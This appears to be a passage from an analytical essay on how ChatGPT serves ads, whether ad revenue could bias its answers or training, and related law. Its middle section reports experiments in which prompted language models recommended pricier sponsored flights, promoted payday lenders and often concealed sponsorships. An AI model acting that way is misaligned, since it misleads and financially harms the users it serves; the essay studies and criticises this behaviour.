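The filters have to apply OpenAI's policies to millions of requests a minute. AdExchanger, which interviewed the engineers, reports that OpenAI turns its written rules into machine learning models. These are meant to distinguish a user discussing their own mental health, where OpenAI allows no ads, from one learning about mental illness in general, where it may allow them. Similarly, a question about a mattress for the guest room is ordinary shopping, but one about a mattress for a bad back is partly about the user's health, so a classifier would have to determine whether our mattress shop may advertise there.

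If users have personalization switched on, the orchestrator can also draw on their past conversations, so an ad unrelated to the answer above it can come from something the user told ChatGPT earlier. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that someone who had planned a hike might see an ad for discounted hiking shoes days later, while asking how to revise a work email.

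### Why the highest bid can lose

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two shops bid for the same space. Shop A offers $4 per click, and the system gives its ad a relevance score of 0.02. Shop B offers $3, and its ad scores 0.03. Search advertising commonly ranks ads by multiplying the two:

Shop A: 4 × 0.02 = 0.08

Shop B: 3 × 0.03 = 0.09

Shop B wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needed to bid to match the runner-up, which here is 0.08 ÷ 0.03, or $2.67 per click. Shop B would have paid the same if it had bid $2.80 and would have lost at $2.60, so it has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. Awan told AdExchanger that OpenAI's pricing is "very similar" to such an auction because the company wants honest bids. He gave no formula, so OpenAI's own calculation may differ from the multiplication in this example.

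A higher bid can lose, and OpenAI presents this as a benefit to users. That is partly right, since people see fewer ads that don't interest them. But if relevance means the predicted chance of a click, the two scores are also what the shops are offering per view, 8 cents and 9 cents. Ranking by these scores then brings in more money than ranking by bid alone, so a company that cared only about revenue would do the same.

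According to AdExchanger, though, the orchestrator checks whether an ad has value for the user before it factors in the advertiser's interest. For example, OpenAI wouldn't show a rental car ad to a traveler who plans to drive their own car. That traveler probably wouldn't have clicked anyway, so the example doesn't show OpenAI giving anything up. The ban on ads in conversations about a user's own mental health is better evidence, because people in distress might well click on an ad for a therapy app.

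### Text that the ad system writes

The ad system also adds a short introduction to every ad, separate from the advertiser's own headline and description. Since 30 October, it has been able to rewrite the advertiser's text by default. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* reports that the system can change or replace the headline and description to suit the conversation, translate them, and send the user to a different page of the advertiser's site. Advertisers can opt out.

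Advertisers using AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model trained on clicks, approved each text before it ran. ChatGPT's ad system can run variations that the advertiser has neither approved nor seen, and Ads Manager does not preview every version. If the system changed "foam mattress" to "mattress that relieves back pain", the shop might not find out until a customer complained. It is unclear from the published accounts whether OpenAI rewards the model that writes these texts for clicks or conversions. If it does, the persuasion experiments described earlier give OpenAI good reason to check the texts' claims as well as measure clicks.

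OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents on 16 September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The advertiser chooses what the agent draws on, such as a product list or help pages, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*.

Users reach the agent by clicking on an ad, so its commercial purpose is clear. But the conversation takes place inside ChatGPT, and people may trust the agent as they trust the ordinary assistant. Answer independence protects the answer above the ad, but it doesn't make the seller's agent impartial. If someone asks the mattress shop's agent whether a cheaper shop sells something similar, the reply comes from a source that the mattress shop controls.

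### How separate are the answers?

According to the engineers' account summarized in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the models and code that choose the ads are separate from those that produce the answer. The ad system receives information from the conversation but passes none back, so the choice of ad does not feed into the answer.

If OpenAI has described the system accurately, it prevents the simplest abuse. The mattress shop can't raise its bid and have ChatGPT praise its mattresses the same day, because the model writing the answer has no information about the bid. Separate code also makes it less likely that an engineer's mistake will let a bid affect the answer.

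Separating the ad system from ChatGPT gives less assurance about training, because a model whose weights already favored a brand could recommend it without any signal from the ad system. OpenAI could keep the two systems separate while ChatGPT is answering and still, in principle, use records of clicks or purchases to train the next version. I know of no evidence that it does. The documents on the ad system describe using conversion data to choose ads and measure campaigns, not to train the assistant.

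The evidence so far meets only one of the four tests for a channel, which is that the conversion data exist. The data clearly reach the ad models, but nobody has shown that they reach the model that writes the answers, so the tests for an effect and for persistence can't be applied yet.

In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president in charge of monetization, ranks user trust first, user value second and advertiser value last. The ranking is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because an executive selling ads would be unlikely to rank users last in public. Shomair also says OpenAI has refused some requests from its advertising partners, but he doesn't specify the requests. This claim would be more convincing if OpenAI published the refusals.

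### What outsiders have checked

In *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, the outside researcher Buchodi examined data exchanged between ChatGPT and the phones of users who had agreed to have their traffic recorded. OpenAI's servers insert the ad into the same stream of data that delivers the answer. Each ad carries four encrypted tokens, which link a click to later activity on the shop's website. A tracking tool on that website, called OAIQ, reports which products the visitor views.

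This independently confirms that OpenAI can connect an ad in a conversation with what the user later does in a shop. The shared stream shows only how the ad and the answer reach the phone, since two separate systems can easily write to the same stream.

Recorded network traffic can't show how OpenAI's servers produced an answer or what rewards shaped the model months earlier. If ChatGPT recommended an advertiser's mattress, the recorded text would look the same whether the model had compared the mattresses fairly, repeated a planted web page, or learned in training to favor advertisers.

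*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly objects that users can't tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favor one product, because they can't see its training data or fine-tuning. That is a fair description of what users can't see, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has made any such adjustment. The Center also doubts that advertisers will stay content with a labeled box when people come to ChatGPT for the conversation.

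Advertisers can't see much more than users can. They get totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions, but not the conversations or the queries the orchestrator wrote. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, Vijaye Raji, told the trade magazine Adweek that advertisers should not expect reports on these. Withholding them protects users' privacy and makes it harder for an advertiser to press for better treatment in a particular kind of conversation. But even an honest advertiser can't tell outsiders which conversations led to its ads.

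OpenAI reported on 26 March that its test of ads in ChatGPT had not affected its measures of consumer trust (the update also appears in the Telugu edition of its launch post, *ChatGPT లో ప్రకటనలను పరీక్షించడం*, 2026). This helps show how people reacted, but trust is a poor measure of whether the answers are independent of the ads. If ads had subtly changed the answers, users who didn't notice would have trusted ChatGPT as much as before.

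### Comparing answers with and without ads

None of these checks compares the answers themselves. Outsiders could do that fairly cheaply, because OpenAI lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages. An auditor could open many free accounts, turn off ads in a random half, ask all of them the same shopping questions, and count how often the answers in each half recommended companies that advertise on ChatGPT. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would work less well, because a paid plan may also use a different model.

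The audit would need many answers, since ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it recommends a certain mattress brand in 30 percent of answers without ads. The auditor would need about 3,800 answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 33 percent, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. An individual user wouldn't notice a rise that small, but it would be valuable to a company selling mattresses to millions of people.

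A difference between the groups would be strong evidence against answer independence. No difference would support OpenAI's account of how it serves ads, but it would not rule out an effect from training. Both groups would be using the same model, so a bias toward the brand in its weights would raise the brand's share in both.

The auditor would have to look for such a preference by following brands across several versions of the model. If brands gained recommendations after they began to advertise, and similar brands that never advertised did not, that would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because a company that starts advertising on ChatGPT probably also pays for articles and reviews elsewhere. Turning off web search would remove the influence of pages that ChatGPT reads while answering, but the new model might have learned from the same articles in pretraining. Only OpenAI's training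 records could settle the question. An outside auditor with access to them could check fairly directly whether any reward or dataset used advertising results.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and commissions

In 2024, Google began putting ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. It placed some of these ads inside the summary under their own label, and matched them to the summary's content as well as to the search. The text of the answer can therefore help determine which ad appears, as in ChatGPT. Google gives advertisers somewhat more information than OpenAI does. Google's reports for its AI search features include a search term that represents its "best approximation of the user's intent", according to Search Engine Journal.

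Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalize the posts and ads people see on its social networks. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may later see an ad for boots on Instagram, and no one could detect this use of the conversation by comparing the assistant's answers. Microsoft's Copilot handles ads more like ChatGPT does, placing them below the answer with a generated line that explains how they relate to the conversation.

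Anthropic has used Claude's lack of ads as a selling point. Its 2026 Super Bowl commercials showed a trainer and a therapist interrupting their advice to promote products. AdExchanger reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of around 225,000 in February. The commercials may not account for the whole increase, but keeping ads out of answers seems to have commercial value too.

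A commission connects revenue more closely to the recommendation, because the company earns money only if the user buys. In November 2025, Sam Altman called it "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a higher ranking, but he was more open to transaction fees that leave recommendations unchanged. Two months earlier, OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a fee on each purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several sellers had the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout.

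That factor may simply have reflected convenience, since buying without leaving the conversation is easier, but it also favored sellers who paid OpenAI over sellers who didn't. If every participating seller paid the same rate, OpenAI would have no reason to prefer one of them over another for the same mattress at the same price, but it would still have a reason to prefer a more expensive mattress. At a hypothetical rate of 2 percent, OpenAI would earn $10 on a $500 mattress, $20 on a $1,000 one, and nothing if ChatGPT told the user to keep their old one.

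## Could ad revenue change answers or training despite the separation?

OpenAI's separate ad system keeps a shop's bid away from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, but advertising could still affect those answers in four ways. A company could name sponsors in the assistant's instructions, train the assistant on ad clicks or purchases, let its ad and answer models share training data, or set product goals that favor longer or more commercial conversations. Experiments show that most assistants will favor a sponsor when told to, and Google's internal emails show how ad revenue can pressure a search team. Nobody has shown that a developer trains its general assistant on advertising results.

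### Assistants told to favor a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, each model to favor airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

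In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model mentioned the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In another test, the user wanted help with a math problem that the model could solve alone, and the sponsors were study services. In another, the user was in financial trouble, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. In these last two tests, the prompt told the model to promote the sponsors when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

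| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Left out the sponsorship when bringing up the sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | at least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often of these four models but was the worst at disclosing the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's answers, so fact-checking alone would have found nothing wrong. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of recommending the sponsored flight to poorer users is 27 percent in one place and 0 in another, so small differences between models don't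 mean much.

Wu and colleagues argue that a model's choice reveals its default, rather than simple obedience to the operator's hint, because the prompt left the decision to the model. Claude's results support this. With the same kind of prompt, Claude mentioned study services in a quarter of its math answers but almost never mentioned payday lenders, so the likely harm to the user evidently affected its choice.

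Telling a model to protect the user doesn't always work. When the prompt told them to consider only the customer's interest, many models recommended the cheap flight more often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it less often, and in many cases they recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. A company that adds such an instruction to its system prompt should therefore test its effect.

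### What a prompted model responds to

Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth. They set the probability of recommending the sponsored flight at

σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁),

where σ turns any number into a probability, c₁ and c₀ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. A high β means that the extra cost to this particular user matters a lot to the choice, and a high γ means that the site's commission does. The number α captures any leaning towards the sponsor that neither of these explains. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission.

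*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open models recommended the expensive flight 47 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 percent. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two OpenAI models, did so at different commissions and levels of wealth.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
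|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission on a $1,350 ticket from 1 percent ($13.50) to 20 percent ($270) hardly affected the model's choice. The model seems to have responded to the hint about sponsors and to whether the user could afford the flight, but little to the site's income. A model trained on commissions might well behave differently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only prompting, so their experiments can't show what such training would do.

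The rates also depend on how researchers count. Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same 1,000 replies from the open models, and the share that recommended the sponsored flight was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. For payday lenders they used a keyword search, which found promotion in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 from the open ones. A keyword search also counts warnings against a lender. The team checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that such errors were below 2 percent, but finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 percent. Even at that error rate, the true rate of promotion would still be very high.

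Users can resist fairly easily if they know what to ask for. Adding a sentence that asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight cut the open models' rate from 47 to 1 percent and the OpenAI models' rate to zero. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open models, cutting their rate to 2.4 percent. The instruction to choose by price probably caused most of the drop. Such an instruction won't help someone in financial trouble who asks for general advice and has no list of loans to compare.

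### Would users notice?

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred people's interests from their conversations and worked suitable products into its answers. They divided 179 participants between a version without ads, one with unlabeled ads, and one with ads and a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49 percent noticed no ads, though with about 60 people in that group, the true figure could plausibly be from 36 to 62 percent. Participants rated the answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than those without ads, but found the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

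ChatGPT's ads appear in a separate box below the answer, so they should be easier to spot. The study is more relevant to sponsorship within the answer, where users might not complain even if there were a problem, so neither the company nor an outsider could treat a lack of complaints as proof that there is none.

These experiments show what models do when told to favor a sponsor. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results are not evidence that any company gives its assistant similar ones. Such instructions would be inconsistent with OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's ad system. A travel site's booking assistant is more likely to have them, since the site already earns commissions on what it recommends.

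A technique for placing ads inside an assistant's answers is also easy to find. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) studies how to do this without slowing the answer down. In its example of a family trip to New York, the answer moves from attractions to accommodation to transport, and the system has to find the right point for each ad.

### Training on clicks and purchases

OpenAI already has the data it would need to train ChatGPT on advertising results, since advertisers' websites report purchases to it. Meta's AdLlama shows that clicks can work as a training reward. A developer might train on purchases without thinking of it as advertising. If ChatGPT recommends a mattress and the user buys it, an engineer could reasonably record the purchase as a sign that the answer was useful.

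Good advice often leads to no purchase. Suppose that 5 percent of users buy a mattress when the assistant recommends one, and none do when it tells them to keep their old one. If each purchase gives a reward of 1, recommending a mattress gets an average reward of 0.05, while advising users to keep the old one gets 0, however good the old one is. Unless another reward makes up the difference, training will push the assistant towards selling.

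No published document shows OpenAI letting ad revenue change ChatGPT's answers or training. An outsider could look for indirect signs by asking each new version of ChatGPT questions whose best answer is to buy nothing. If ChatGPT gave that answer less often after advertising began, that would be a reason to suspect ad revenue, although a change in the pretraining data or in users' ratings could have the same effect.

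Ad revenue could also influence the model without any ad data entering the training set. If the company compared ad clicks per user when choosing between two finished versions, it could favor the more commercial one, just as choosing by retention can favor a flattering one. OpenAI's published accounts of its A/B tests don't rule this out.

### Shared models and examples

An ad model and an assistant may start as copies of the same pretrained model, but training one copy does not change the other. For example, Meta built AdLlama from Llama 2 Chat, and training AdLlama on clicks did not change the weights of Llama 2 Chat. The assistant is affected only if it receives something from the ad model, such as text the ad model wrote, or if the company trains one model to do both jobs.

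Conversations with Sponsored Agents, the advertisers' chatbots that OpenAI is testing inside ChatGPT, are one possible source of such text. If a developer included these conversations with ordinary ones in its next round of training, the assistant would learn from answers written on behalf of sellers. OpenAI knows which conversations are sponsored and could easily leave them out, so the danger is more that it would include them by accident than on purpose.

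Other shared material would be harder to screen. The smaller Olmo 3 model became more sycophantic after training on answer pairs that nobody had chosen for flattery. Training on an ad model's outputs might likewise make an assistant more inclined to sell, even if those outputs never mention a product, though nobody has tested this.

### How ad revenue put pressure on Google Search

Web search has long combined answers with ads. In the 1998 paper that introduced Google, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned that ad-funded search engines would be biased towards advertisers and away from consumers. Their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" included a study on the dangers of phoning while driving. They argued that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying this result to its advertisers.

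Google later sold ads but kept the ads team apart from the people who ran search. Emails by Fisher and Dischler from February 2019, made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, show pressure on that separation. They say the ads side declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm, because search revenue was falling behind forecast. One reason was that people were searching less than expected, so Dischler and a colleague asked the Search and Chrome browser teams to investigate urgently.

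Google's search executives discussed a draft company goal of increasing commercial searches by 2 percent that year (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2023). Shashi Thakur objected that helping people find things faster could reduce the number of searches, and that his team couldn't fine-tune that number "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys." Nick Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team controlled the price and wanted the search team to do more to increase the quantity. Ben Gomes, who ran search, concluded that "we are getting too close to the money."

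The ads side in this exchange wanted more searches, and nobody proposed ranking an advertiser's page higher. A search engine can get more searches by becoming worse, as the bug at Bing showed. A company can therefore keep its ranking system free of ads and still have a financial reason to make it less efficient.

The emails also show resistance. Gomes thought his team could help investigate the drop in searches but not the drop in revenue. Google removed the growth figure from the published goal, but Thakur wrote that it did so because a colleague feared leaks, and he still expected an internal target. Search Engine Journal's *Emails Show Google Search & Ad Execs Working Together* describes a 2017 document that acknowledges the search team's reluctance to do anything that might hurt users. But MediaPost's *Emails Show Google Ads, Search, Chrome Execs Plotting To Boost Revenue* reports that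 the search team worked with Dischler's group to speed up a new mobile layout that would help ad revenue.

Google argued in court that it had won about 90 percent of the search market with a better product and that its advances had benefited the public, as reported in The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). This defense addresses the charge of monopoly more directly than the concern about query growth. Still, the emails don't prove that Google made its results worse to get more searches, or that any advertiser gained a better ranking. They were also selected for a lawsuit, so they may overemphasize one bad month.

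### The same pressure on ChatGPT

Fox's comparison applies to ChatGPT too. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 conversations are commercial enough to show one ad, at $60 per 1,000 views, so OpenAI earns $6. If ChatGPT ends more of its answers with a question that steers people towards shopping, and the number rises to 120, OpenAI earns $7.20, or 20 percent more, without favoring any advertiser. It would have this incentive even if advertisers' bids never influenced the answers.

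OpenAI needs the revenue to keep growing. According to a Ukrainian report by Дорошенко, *ChatGPT заробляє мільярди на рекламі, поки ЄС готує для OpenAI «теплий» прийом*, ChatGPT's ads reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. That is only 40 percent of the $2.5 billion target that Digiday mentioned. OpenAI has also allowed advertisers to promote more kinds of products. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports that the company's ad rules changed four times between March and August. These changes show that OpenAI is willing to revise its limits on advertising, though a change in the ad rules doesn't alter ChatGPT's answers.

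Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads, has a similar concern, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. She had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI's models were built and priced. In her New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she accepts that AI is expensive and that ads can help pay for it. But she objects to advertising built on what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, because it could manipulate them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises. Her experience makes her judgment worth taking seriously, but she is judging incentives, not reporting that an ad changed an answer.

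Subscriptions give OpenAI a reason to keep ads from biasing its models. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* cites a company figure of more than 50 million subscribers. If each paid $8 a month, the US price of the cheapest plan, they would bring in $4.8 billion a year, nearly five times ad revenue at its August rate. The real total could be quite different, since prices vary by plan and country. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, but if they use the same model as everyone else, a commercial bias in its weights would make their answers worse too, and OpenAI would be risking subscription income to increase its smaller income from ads.

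Competitors add to the risk. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, and the jump in downloads around its Super Bowl commercials suggests that some people care about this. Such a pledge removes the incentive to create more space for ads, but a company funded by subscriptions still has an incentive to keep people using the product, because it loses money when they leave.

Trust and competition are best at deterring changes that users can see. If ChatGPT recommended an obviously poor mattress because a shop had paid for it, the scandal could cost OpenAI far more than the ad was worth. A slight increase in shopping suggestions would be much harder to notice, and each one might seem helpful. I therefore expect any pressure from ad revenue to affect the choice of follow-up questions before it leads to paid rankings, but so far there is no evidence of either.

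### What the law covers

US rules already cover the most obvious form of sponsored answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* quotes a 2015 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, under which promotional messages are deceptive if they mislead people into believing they are impartial. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2020 FTC complaint about rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. A hidden instruction to favor a sponsor would fit these descriptions well, but a general tendency to recommend buying things, learned from purchase data, would fit less well because no advertiser would have paid for any particular answer.

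UK law takes a similar approach. Mondaq's *Advertising In ChatGPT*, a legal commentary published after ads reached British users in August 2026, explains that a 2024 consumer law bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is clear. Even ChatGPT's labeled ads may not be clear enough, because OpenAI uses the label "Sponsored". Guidance from the committee that writes Britain's advertising code warns against that label because it is too ambiguous.

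The European Union has done the most to give outsiders access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, the designation requires a yearly outside audit, data access for approved researchers and a public archive of ads, with fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue for violations. It is not a finding of wrongdoing. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* gives January 2027 as the deadline to comply.

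The duties that come with the designation apply to ChatGPT's search function, so it is unclear how far they cover a recommendation that the model writes without searching the web (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature*, a service classed as a search engine may also escape the law's ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data, because the ban applies to platforms. OpenAI's own rules would then govern much of what worries Hitzig.

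The ad archive could still help to test whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. It must show who paid for each ad, how long the ad ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Researchers could use these records to find when each brand started advertising, which they would need for the before-and-after comparison described earlier. The archive won't contain training data, but the Commission can investigate the systems behind ChatGPT, so it may be able to ask OpenAI about rewards and datasets that researchers can't see.
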